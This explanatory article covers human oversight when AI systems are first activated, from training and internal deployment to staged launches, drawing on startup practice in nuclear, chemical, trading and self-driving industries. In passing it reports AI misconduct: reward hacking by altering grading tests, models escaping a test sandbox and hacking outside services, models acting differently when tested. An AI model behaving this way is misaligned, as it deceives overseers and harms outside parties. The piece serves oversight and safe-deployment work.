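# Human oversight when an AI system is first switched on: who watches, how a staged launch works, and who answers when oversight is skipped

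## What counts as launching an AI system, and why is the start risky?

The launch of an AI system usually means the day a company opens it to the public. That day is often too late for questions of safety, so this section uses the narrower term *activation* for the moment a system, or a new version of it, first runs with the power to affect anything outside itself. A large AI system typically goes through several activations, and the public sees only the last few.

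How much a system can affect depends heavily on what its makers connect it to. A language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text) can do little if it only returns answers to a researcher's screen. If it is connected to tools, the same model can run code, send messages or move money. Engineers call a model that acts through tools over many steps an *agent*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists things an agent may do that its user didn't intend, including deleting files, making unauthorised payments and making private data public.

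Older branches of engineering have terms for starting a system carefully. *Bring-up* means starting a new system part by part and checking each part before the next. *Commissioning* is the planned, documented process of testing and starting a system until its owner accepts it for normal use. Work stops at *hold points* until a named person approves going on, and the recorded choice to proceed or stop is a *go/no-go decision*. AI companies have adopted some of these terms. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the term "go/no-go check" for the 24-hour review it ran on Claude Mythos Preview before opening the model to its wider staff.

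### The activations in order

The first activation can come during training. After learning from text, a model usually goes through *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts a task many times, a grading program or another model gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody specifies the desired behaviour step by step, so training relies on the reward to represent it. When the reward doesn't match the desired behaviour, the result is *reward hacking*, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to receive high rewards without achieving the intended outcome. For example, a coding model might alter the tests that grade its program and leave the program broken. Training then reinforces that behaviour just as it would reinforce fixing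 the program.

When the training tasks involve running code or using the web, the model's actions reach the company's computers and, through them, any network those computers can reach. Developers try to confine these actions to a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment. The programmers (the engineers and researchers who build, train and start the system) begin the training run and follow its progress, but they cannot read everything the model does. Software reads much of it, partly through *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which automatically checks the model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour.

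OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had ranked its most advanced reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk workloads, but had not monitored every training run that used tools. A serious enough alert now pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is an example of *stop authority*, the recognised right to halt a system without first asking permission.

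Evaluation overlaps with training, because evaluators test *snapshots*, which are saved versions of the model taken during or after training. They often test several, including "helpful-only" versions that lack safeguards and so show what the model can do without them. The people present are the company's own evaluators and, for some tests, outside groups, which for Mythos Preview included government organisations. Evaluation can be risky even though nobody is relying on the model for real work, because evaluators sometimes ask a model to attack a computer or escape its confinement to learn whether it can. If the sandbox fails, the model may reach other people's machines. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Axios' *OpenAI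 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluation.

*Internal deployment*, the use of a model by the company that made it, often comes before any public release. The model now starts doing real work, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says includes writing code, running experiments, and training, evaluating and monitoring other models. It may be able to read private code, start training runs and change software on company servers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the narrow, logged access that outside customers get. The people closest to the model are employees who have their own jobs to do and are focused on the task they gave it.

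In a limited outside release, the system reaches other organisations' data and equipment, and those organisations' staff are closer to it than its makers are. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes the release of a later model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 has added safeguards and is for general use. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in certain fields, for vetted people and organisations. Two techniques can make this step smaller. In a *canary release*, the company gives a new version to a small share of users or traffic before the rest. In *shadow mode*, it runs the system on real inputs and records the outputs, but nobody acts on them.

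After general release, the system can also reach whatever its users connect it to. The person present is now usually the user, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user has to supervise the agent while trying to get something done with it. European Union law distinguishes the *provider*, which develops and supplies the system, from the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is a deployer.

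The last kind of activation may not involve a new model. When a user gives an existing assistant access to a bank account, or a company lets its agent send emails without review, the system can affect things it couldn't before. Often nobody from the developer is present or even knows about the change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends expanding an agent's permissions only as it shows that it is reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

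Real projects do not follow this order strictly. Evaluators test snapshots while training continues, and each new version starts the sequence again. A company may also return to the previous version or state after a fault, which is called *rollback*.

### Why the risk gathers at the start

One reason the start is risky is that tests only partly resemble actual use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company then paused access. OpenAI concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. Anthropic gives a more specific cause in its system card for Mythos Preview (the document reporting the model's tests and known risks). Anthropic had difficulty making its automated tests imitate long working sessions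 on networked computers, which is where the worst behaviour appeared. Both companies were describing their own products, but neither had much to gain by admitting that its tests fell short.

Better tests would narrow this gap but not close it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are meant to work in varied settings without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers.

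Staff also have no experience of how a new model behaves, and what they learned from the previous one may mislead them. Anthropic wrote that it was "not aware of the level of risk" that early versions of Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed them internally. On tests that isolated the model's decision-making, every version the company had used appeared less risky than recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The added danger came from the model's greater capability and the new tasks this made possible. An employee who trusted the older model therefore had apparent grounds for trusting the new one more, when a mistake could do more damage.

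Rolling back the software also cannot undo some mistakes, such as sending a message or publishing a secret. Asking a person for approval after an agent has taken an irreversible action does not help either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "notification rather than control". Anthropic urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where reckless actions could lead to harms that are hard to reverse. Such harm can happen at any time in a system's life, but at the start the people in charge know least about which actions to block.

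### Internal deployment and the safeguards that are not yet running

The protections a company builds for its customers may not be in place when its own staff begin using a model. The fullest early account of this problem is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization" and describes three features that distinguish it from public release.

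The first is that the safeguards are different, and possibly weaker. A company can start using a model internally at any stage of its safety work, including before it has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, which creates some pressure to relax them for colleagues. The company also has weaker commercial reasons to make a product safe when no customer will see it. Staff may then discover what the model can do by using it themselves, which the industry calls "dogfooding", and learn of a weakness only after something has failed.

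The second feature is privileged access. The company may give access to all staff, chosen teams or a few leaders, and each choice has a drawback. Company-wide access means that users' expertise varies widely, while restricting the model to a few executives leaves almost nobody able to hold them to account. Other AI systems may also use the model, with or without human supervision.

Privileged uses are the third source of risk. Internal uses range from answering an employee's routine questions to working as an independent "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions on a project. The most sensitive are those that *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls privileged tasks. These tasks, such as generating training data or evaluating models, materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, and a fault in them can pass into the next model.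 Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that corrupted training data or evaluations could have effects that compound over time and are difficult to detect.

In 2025 much of this was conjecture, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged, because outsiders could see very little of what companies did internally. Disclosures in 2026 support part of it. Anthropic confirmed that versions without safeguards exist during training, and that it had previously allowed internal use as soon as it judged a snapshot ready. But the evidence does not show that internal safeguards are always weaker than those for released models. In August 2026 OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran its unreleased model Astra with tools.

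The period of internal use can be long. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview available to staff for at least six weeks before announcing it. Testing just before public release comes after all of that. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for developers, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such testing "does nothing" to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use.

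OpenAI draws a more favourable lesson from its own experience. Because it had given its long-running model to a limited group and monitored the results, it could find the faults, cut off access and repair the safeguards before more people were exposed. That is a fair argument for starting inside the company, where the users are few and known, but only if someone is watching and can stop the system.

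### Three forms of human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed to reduce risk. An organisation has to assign the role and train the person for it, so merely being present does not count. An *overseer* is a person who has been assigned the role and is able to intervene, which requires enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough control to act on it.

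Human oversight takes several forms, which people often lump together as "human in the loop". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group in 2019, name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. In the strict sense, a human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system as it runs and can step in. Human-in-command is broader and is usually taken to include the decision whether to use a system at all. In its weakest form, a person approves the launch and nothing afterwards.

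Approving each action gives the tightest control over a short task, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as impossible for long and complex chains of actions. Users who face a stream of requests also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. OpenAI found that each step in a harmful course of action can look acceptable on its own, so even an attentive approver can miss the harm.

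Watching with the power to intervene suits long tasks better, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats it as the proper meaning of human oversight. But the overseer has to notice a fault in time to act. Approving only the launch avoids this problem, since the approver can study the evidence while the system is still off, but it doesn't protect against anything the evidence didn't show.

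An organisation can combine these forms, for example by requiring approval for payments and deletions while a person watches everything else. Each time it activates a system, it needs to know who will watch the system, how to start and stop it, and who is accountable if the watching fails or never happens.

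## How do other industries start up a dangerous or automated system?

Nuclear power, chemical manufacturing, algorithmic trading and self-driving cars all have established procedures for the first hours of a new system. Reactors and chemical plants can kill people if they fail. Trading programs and self-driving cars act faster than a person can approve each action, which makes them more like AI agents.

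### Nuclear reactors

On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a racquets court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. It was a stack of graphite bricks with uranium embedded in it. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, which creates a chain reaction. The reproduction factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. The reaction fades if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. At 1 the reaction sustains itself, and the reactor is called *critical*. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing one in lowers *k* and pulling it out raises *k*.

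According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi's team built thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction before building the final one. Measurements during construction let Fermi predict almost exactly which brick would make the final pile critical. On 1 December, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, who led the two construction crews, measured the finished pile and were certain that it would run as soon as someone withdrew the rods. They had agreed not to try this without Fermi and the rest of the group, so they locked the rods and waited until morning. This was, in effect, a hold point. There was pressure to go on because the army was already negotiating for a plant that relied on the unproved design and eventually became a $350 million project.

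The next morning Fermi stood with Zinn, Anderson and Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the chain-reaction work, at the instruments on a balcony about ten feet above the floor. George Weil stood below and moved the last control rod by hand, on Fermi's orders. Weil could stop the reaction by pushing the rod back in, and an automatic rod would also go in if the neutron count passed a set level. A weighted emergency rod, called Zip, hung from a rope tied to the balcony, and Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut the rope with an axe in an emergency, such as Weil becoming incapacitated, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. Three more men stood ready on a platform above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution, which absorbs neutrons. Each group rehearsed its part. Hilberry later recalled, in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology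 Legacy*, that he "felt silly as hell" because everyone knew the science was right.

At 10:37 a.m., with the other rods out, Fermi told Weil to pull the last one until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. The counters sped up, and Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the pen recording neutron activity would level off. It levelled off there a few minutes later. Weil withdrew the rod another foot, then six inches, then twice more, and each time Fermi correctly predicted how the instruments would move. He then ordered the automatic rod back in as a check, and the count dropped. Soon after the team pulled it out again, the automatic rod slammed in by itself because they had set its trigger level too low, and Fermi suggested they break for lunch.

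They continued this way until about 3:25 p.m., when Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out one more foot and told Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing. He calculated the rate of rise several times before announcing that the reaction was self-sustaining. At 3:53 he ordered Zip back in, and the count fell.

Fermi could make these predictions because anyone with a neutron counter can measure how close a reactor is to the critical point. A few neutrons are always present from atoms that split on their own. Each of them leads on average to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on, so the total settles at 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k) times the original supply. This multiple is 10 at k = 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. An operator can plot the inverse of the count against the amount of fuel or the position of a rod. The line falls towards zero as the reactor nears criticality,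 so after each safe step the operator can extend it to estimate where the reactor will become critical.

Plant operators still keep this graph. *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Regulatory Guide 1.68, 2013), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes it in a much longer procedure for commercial reactors. The guide describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations, and a plant owner may propose another.

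Before loading any fuel into the reactor, staff test equipment such as pumps, valves and alarms, and try out the emergency procedures. They then load the fuel, bring the reactor to criticality and run low-power tests, normally below 5 percent of full power. After that they raise the power in steps, with major tests at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, the NRC recommends hold points at the first three of these levels as a minimum. At each hold point, designated people evaluate the results, and management must approve the next increase. Owners have typically allowed at least nine months for the tests before fuel loading and at least three months for those after it, and the NRC expects anyone who plans to go much faster to justify the schedule.

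The automatic shutdown settings also change at each step. A reactor shuts itself down when neutron activity passes a limit called a *trip point*. For the first approach to criticality, staff set the trip point to its lowest value, roughly 5 to 20 percent of full power. Before each later power increase, they reset it to no more than 20 percent beyond the next level. A surge during an early stage should therefore trigger a shutdown long before the reactor reaches full power.

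A senior licensed operator with no other duties supervises the fuel loading directly. At least two people must be present wherever staff handle fuel, and they keep in constant voice contact with the control room. Staff write down in advance how the core should respond to each addition of fuel and what they will do if it responds differently. The procedure also lists reasons to stop. The NRC gives four examples: an unexpected change in neutron multiplication, a lost voice link, a failed neutron detector and a failed emergency system for adding boron, which absorbs neutrons. Only the first is a problem in the core itself. The other three mean that staff can no longer monitor the reactor properly or shut it down, so they stop even if the reactor seems to be working normally.

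The NRC also recommends ordering the tests so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. This principle would be easy to apply to AI. A company that relies on monitoring software to catch a new model's mistakes would have to show that the software works before letting the model act.

### Chemical plants

US chemical plants have to pass a check before the dangerous material arrives. The federal workplace rule 29 CFR 1910.119, published as eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, aims to prevent catastrophic releases of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals, or to limit their consequences. Paragraph (i) requires the employer to carry out a *pre-startup safety review* of any new facility. A modified facility needs one too if the change is significant enough to alter the plant's written safety information. *Pre-Startup Safety Review* (2014),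 a summary of the rule, lists four things that the employer must confirm before introducing a highly hazardous chemical:

- The construction and equipment match the design specifications.
- Safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and are adequate.
- For a new facility, the employer has performed a process hazard analysis, which is a systematic study of what could go wrong, and has resolved or implemented its recommendations. A modified facility must meet the rule's separate requirements for managing changes.
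- Each employee involved in operating the process has completed training.

A parallel environmental rule, 40 CFR 68.77, has the same four items in the text that J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, reproduces.

The item on hazard analysis requires the employer to deal with each recommendation before startup, not just list it for later. The rule also covers modified facilities, so a similar rule for AI would require a new review whenever a company gave an existing agent a new tool.

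Paragraph (i) does not specify who must sign, leaves the employer to judge whether the procedures are "adequate", and does not require the plant to start at reduced output. The review it requires is also easy to treat as paperwork. Chemical Processing's *Perform A Proper Pre-Startup Safety Review* (2018) warns that time and budget pressure often tempt plants to rush or skip it.

### Trading algorithms

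In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to buy or sell and sends the orders itself. Losses can build up within minutes, as they did at the American firm Knight Capital in 2012. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the European Union's requirements for firms that trade this way.

Under Article 5, a firm must establish clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before it deploys or substantially updates one. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or update, so a regulator can later identify who made the decision.

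Article 8, on "controlled deployment", requires the firm to set limits before the algorithm starts on the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of trading venues it sends orders to. These limits restrict the damage if the tests missed a fault. The regulation doesn't give any figures, so a firm could comply with limits so generous that they have little effect. It also doesn't specify how long an algorithm must run without problems before the firm raises the limits.

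The firm must also have "kill functionality" under Article 12, which the European Commission defines as the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. To cancel orders selectively, staff need to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one, and the regulation requires this too. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever the algorithm bought.

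Article 16 requires the trader in charge of the algorithm to watch the trading in real time, alongside either the firm's risk management staff or an independent risk control function, which must not report to the trader and must be able to hold the trader to account. The trader is likely to know best what the algorithm should be doing. The second set of people makes it less likely that only the person who hopes to profit from the algorithm will judge whether something looks wrong.

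The monitoring systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. The firm's response has no fixed deadline but must come "as soon as possible". An algorithm can send many orders while a person reads a warning, so real-time monitoring works only alongside the limits in Article 8 and automatic checks on each order before it leaves the firm. The people monitoring mainly deal with what these automatic controls let through.

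### Self-driving cars

California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages for a driverless service, each of which requires a permit from the department. The manufacturer tests with a safety driver in the vehicle, then tests without one, and then applies to deploy the vehicles commercially. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 miles for a heavy one.

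The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for test drivers in the first stage. The driver must monitor the vehicle and be able to take control immediately. The article disqualifies anyone who was at fault in an injury crash in the previous three years or has a drink-driving conviction from the previous ten. Training must cover recovering from hazardous situations and match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology. The manufacturer cannot charge the public for rides during testing. Rules like these do not guarantee that the driver will react in time, as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 showed.

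To move to the next stage, the manufacturer must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this requirement with the safety assessments that the federal government only encourages manufacturers to submit. It also notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV wide discretion. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer seeking deployment to certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads.

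The mileage figures provide less evidence than they seem to. If a fleet drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of miles) gives 95 percent confidence only that its injury crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. Roughly one person dies per 80 million miles driven on American roads. The required miles can reveal common faults, such as a car that brakes for no reason, but they provide almost no evidence about the rarest and worst ones, which the safety case has to cover.

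The rules are stronger when something changes. A manufacturer with a driverless testing permit needs the DMV's approval to enter a new area, use a new type of road, change its operating hours or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, among other changes. Before it can apply, its light vehicles must complete another 25,000 miles with test drivers. The DMV can also roll back operations without suspending the whole permit. It can reduce the fleet, the area or the hours, or require a driver in the car again, while leaving most of the service running.

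These rules may not last in their present form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a labour union, have vowed legal action and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn the rules. Companies that carry paying passengers also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

Waymo and Tesla have removed their on-board supervisors in different ways. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. In San Francisco, it began driverless rides in March 2022 with its own employees as passengers and later admitted the public. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee on board. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said the company was mixing a few cars without employees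 into a fleet that still carried them, and would increase the share over time. This is close to a canary release. Texas had no mileage requirements like California's when the service began, so Tesla chose the pace itself.

People still supervise a car remotely after the supervisor inside it is removed. In California, a manufacturer must continuously monitor the status of a driverless car and its communication link. A *remote assistant*, who advises the car from elsewhere when it meets a situation it can't handle, must be able to bring it to a controlled stop. The manufacturer decides how many assistants to have available and must explain to the DMV how it chooses that number. One person may therefore be responsible for many cars, unlike a test driver, who watches only one.

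### What the procedures have in common

Before they let a system run, all four industries put in writing what it must do. A team that wrote the criteria after seeing the results could easily accept whatever had happened. The NRC requires the most. The plant's designers help set the acceptance criteria, which must allow for measurement error, and the test procedures have spaces for signatures.

Three of the industries also increase exposure gradually, but they measure it differently. Reactor operators use the percentage of full power, trading firms use the volume and value of orders, and California uses whether a driver is present and the conditions in which the car may operate. The chemical review is a single hold point with no steps after it. It can catch a missing valve or an untrained operator, but not a fault that appears only when the plant is running. This makes it the weakest model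 for a system whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Every industry needs a way to stop the system, and the best practice is to test that mechanism first. Fermi's automatic rod interrupted the experiment before lunch, which showed that the rod worked. Staff at modern reactors test the automatic and manual shutdown systems after loading the fuel and before the first approach to criticality. They also measure how quickly the control rods go in, and retest any that are unusually slow or fast.

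Stopping does not always make a system safe, however, so whoever designs the stop has to decide what condition it should leave the system in. A car that halts in a traffic lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance, so California requires manufacturers to explain how the car will reach a stable stop and, where practicable, move away from traffic. A trading firm that stops its algorithm may still need to sell what the algorithm has bought. Interrupting an AI agent halfway through moving a company's files could leave them in a worse state than letting it finish.

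Good records help people find the cause of a fault and identify who made each decision. The NRC recommends recording everyone who observed a test, what they found and what staff did about any deficiency. If the owner accepts equipment that did not perform as predicted, the startup report must give the reason for accepting it. The European trading rules require a record of each material software change, including who made it and who approved it. California requires a recorder that captures at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

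Outside scrutiny varies much more. NRC inspectors examine procedures and watch some of the tests, but examining a procedure does not count as approving it. The California DMV decides whether a manufacturer may move to the next stage. The chemical and trading rules let the company decide whether to start.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Starting a nuclear reactor is the most famous example of a careful start, but in some ways it is the least like starting an AI system. Physicists know which quantity controls a chain reaction and can measure it from a safe distance. Nobody has found an equivalent quantity for a language model. A developer can count how often a model misbehaves with one set of tools, but has no formula for predicting from that count how it will behave with another set.

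New access may also lead to new kinds of behaviour. Raising a reactor from 25 to 50 percent power produces more of the same reaction. But letting an agent send emails when it could previously only read them gives it a new way to cause harm, and its record of reading emails is little help in predicting how it will behave. Unlike a reactor, a model can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. The failures that OpenAI's long-running model showed only in internal use fit this pattern.

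Reactor operators also have time to react, thanks to a physical delay that computer programs lack. A small share of the neutrons from splitting atoms emerges seconds or even a minute late, so a reactor only just past the critical point gains power slowly. The NRC recommends approaching criticality so that power takes at least about 30 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7.

Another difficulty is that a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same flaws, whereas a reactor is one machine in one place. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing this. If the agent is then released and performs a million tasks in a day, it will cause about a hundred harmful incidents, even though the model hasn't changed since the trial.

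These are good reasons to doubt that a successful early stage proves the next one safe, but much weaker reasons to abandon stages. A company that can't predict what will happen has more need to limit how much can go wrong before it finds out. In the same example, the company could run stages of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 tasks, stopping to examine the results after each. It would have about a 75 percent chance of encountering the fault by the end of the third stage, probably after one or two incidents instead of a hundred.

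Older industries also start up systems whose behaviour they cannot predict perfectly. One purpose of the NRC's test programme is to check the models that engineers use to predict how a nuclear plant will behave. Chemical engineers know that a reaction that is mild in a flask can run away in a large tank, because heat production grows with volume while cooling depends on surface area. Trading and self-driving cars are closer to AI, since both involve software that a company can copy widely. Their rules limit orders or operating conditions to deal with uncertainty, and California requires more supervised testing when those conditions change.

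Smaller steps help only if somebody would notice a fault when it appeared and the company could survive or repair the first few failures. They are little use against a fault that stays hidden until the system has a particular kind of access, or one that does irreparable harm the first time. In those cases the company has to withhold the access or contain the damage some other way. Some steps that look indivisible can still be divided. Instead of giving an agent full control of an email account, a company can first let it write drafts that nobody sends, then let it email a few colleagues, and only then customers.

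The nuclear practice of predicting each result in advance could also be useful for AI, even without physics to base the predictions on. Before opening a new level of access, an AI team could write down what it expects to see in the logs and stop if the results are clearly different, even if nothing harmful has happened. Its predictions would probably be much worse than Fermi's. Frequent surprises would slow the launch, but they would also be evidence that the team did not yet understand the system well enough to take larger steps.

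## What does a staged launch of an AI system require, step by step?

In a staged launch, a new AI system gets more access or more users in steps, and after each step someone decides whether to continue, wait or go back. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written this into the government's technical standard for AI. Under *Statement 35*, government agencies "must" phase in a new system, for example by splitting traffic between the old and new versions, and must check that all of it is ready, including the code, model and data. The requirement for going back is weaker, as *Statement 36* says only that agencies "should" have a rollback strategy. The standard gives no percentages or waiting times, and when the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced it, it only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying it.

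Several papers from 2026 go into more detail, but the fullest are proposals without field results. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether an agent may keep a change it has made to itself, and tests the statistics on simulated data. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) sets out how a bank could phase in oversight of agents that write code, but has no data from a company that did so. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a program that checks each action an agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. The paper reports tests of the program on artificial cases, but not of the phased introduction it recommends.

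Together, the standard and the proposals suggest seven stages:

| Stage | Condition for entering | What the team measures | Who signs | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness review | The version no longer changes | Test results against limits set in advance | Accountable owner | A serious fault, or any change to the version |
| Stop and rollback drill | Signed review | Time to halt every action; time to restore the old version | Head of operations | Something keeps running, or the restore loses data |
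| Restricted start | Both drills passed | Attempts to exceed permissions; gaps in the logs | Accountable owner and security lead | A forbidden action, or an action missing from the logs |
| Shadow mode | Permissions and logs work | Differences from the current system or staff | Manager of the work concerned | A serious error, or differences nobody can explain |
| Canary release | Differences explained; overseer on duty | Harmful acts, errors, complaints, cases passed to staff | Accountable owner and someone outside the project | One serious harm, or a measure past its limit |
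| Wider release | Enough clean tasks at the previous share | The same, plus the load on staff and other systems | The same two people, at every increase | The same |
| Handover | Stable full release; trained operators | Alerts, response times, gradual changes in behaviour | Launch team and operations team | A new version, a new tool or an unexplained alert |

Each signature marks a hold point, like those in the start-up of a nuclear plant. The standard and the papers give little guidance on who should sign at each one, so an organisation has to choose. The Digital Transformation Agency's 2026 addendum on AI agents requires agencies to assign human accountability for the agents' decisions. The person given that accountability is the obvious choice to approve most of the steps.

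### Readiness, stopping and going back

Lonkar requires the team to freeze the new version before testing it on fresh cases, because a readiness review means little if the version keeps changing. If the team uses the results to improve the version, it must test the improved version on new cases. The new version must beat the current one on at least one main objective by a margin set in advance, and must not fall by more than a set amount on any ability the team wants to protect. A high score elsewhere cannot make up for breaking an absolute requirement, such as a limit on which tools the agent may use.

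*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a simpler rule for a working chat system, based on three layers of tests. The release goes ahead only if every check in all three layers passes. If some checks in a layer fail but at least 60 percent pass, the release is held for a person to examine. If fewer pass, it is blocked. So far only one layer is applied automatically, and a person considers the results of the other two when deciding. A pass rate counts every failed check equally, so a team that uses one also needs absolute limits like Lonkar's.

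The review must also be able to end in a decision not to launch. The Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* advises developers to define in advance when they should not release a model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other cyber security agencies co-wrote, recommends considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process.

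The next step is to show that the system can be stopped. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to set minimum technical requirements for an agent's kill switch. A team can test the switch by giving the agent a long dummy task, stopping it halfway and measuring the time until its last action ends. The test should cover everything the agent has started elsewhere, such as scheduled jobs and other agents, because these may keep running after the main program stops.

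The team should rehearse rollback separately. Lonkar describes rollback as a tested recovery procedure that may have to restore the agent's memory, its tool versions and the settings that direct traffic to it. Restoring the old instructions may not be enough, because the old version may be unable to read records that the new one has saved in a different format. The team should also identify irreversible actions before the launch begins and control them more strictly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes tested rollback and monitoring a condition of full deployment. Testing both before the first real task is safer, because the team may need them during the canary.

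### The restricted start and shadow mode

In a restricted start, a few known people give the system low-risk work, and its tools can read information but not change it. TechInformed reports that the six cyber security agencies recommend beginning with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy. This stage is mainly for checking whether the limits hold and the logs record everything. Kang puts recording and monitoring in place before any agent gets permission to release code.

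*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that helps run online services, divides an agent's authority into five levels. At the lowest level, the agent analyses data that people supply. At the next three, it recommends actions, then investigates with read-only access, then carries out actions that a person has approved. At the highest level, it carries out reversible actions of kinds approved beforehand. A read-only investigator needs a budget and a rule for when to stop. The highest level also needs canaries (trials on a small part of the service), checks on the result of each action and a kill switch. Researchers evaluated most of the surveyed systems only on analysis, recommendation or investigation, so there is much less evidence about agents that can change things.

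Shadow mode tests the system on real inputs. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes running the new version beside the current one on the same live inputs and measuring how far their outputs differ. The new version may be right where they differ, so someone who knows the work has to judge a sample of the differences. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for a company's first agent, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline". It can reveal missing data, fragile links between systems and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. For example, a clerk may know that one supplier always swaps the day and the month and correct every invoice by hand, whereas the agent would take the dates as written.

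Shadow mode works best for single decisions. If a support agent drafts a question asking a customer for an order number, nobody sends it, so the customer never answers and the team can't see what the agent would have done next. The team can simulate the customer, or have a person approve and send each message, but neither is quite the same as letting the agent work on its own. Long tasks therefore remain largely untested at this stage.

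Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use "shadow mode" differently. Their checking program records what it would have blocked, but the agent's actions still take effect. This helps them correct the checker but gives no protection from the agent. A company that reports a trial "in shadow mode" should say which meaning it intends.

### How many tasks a canary needs

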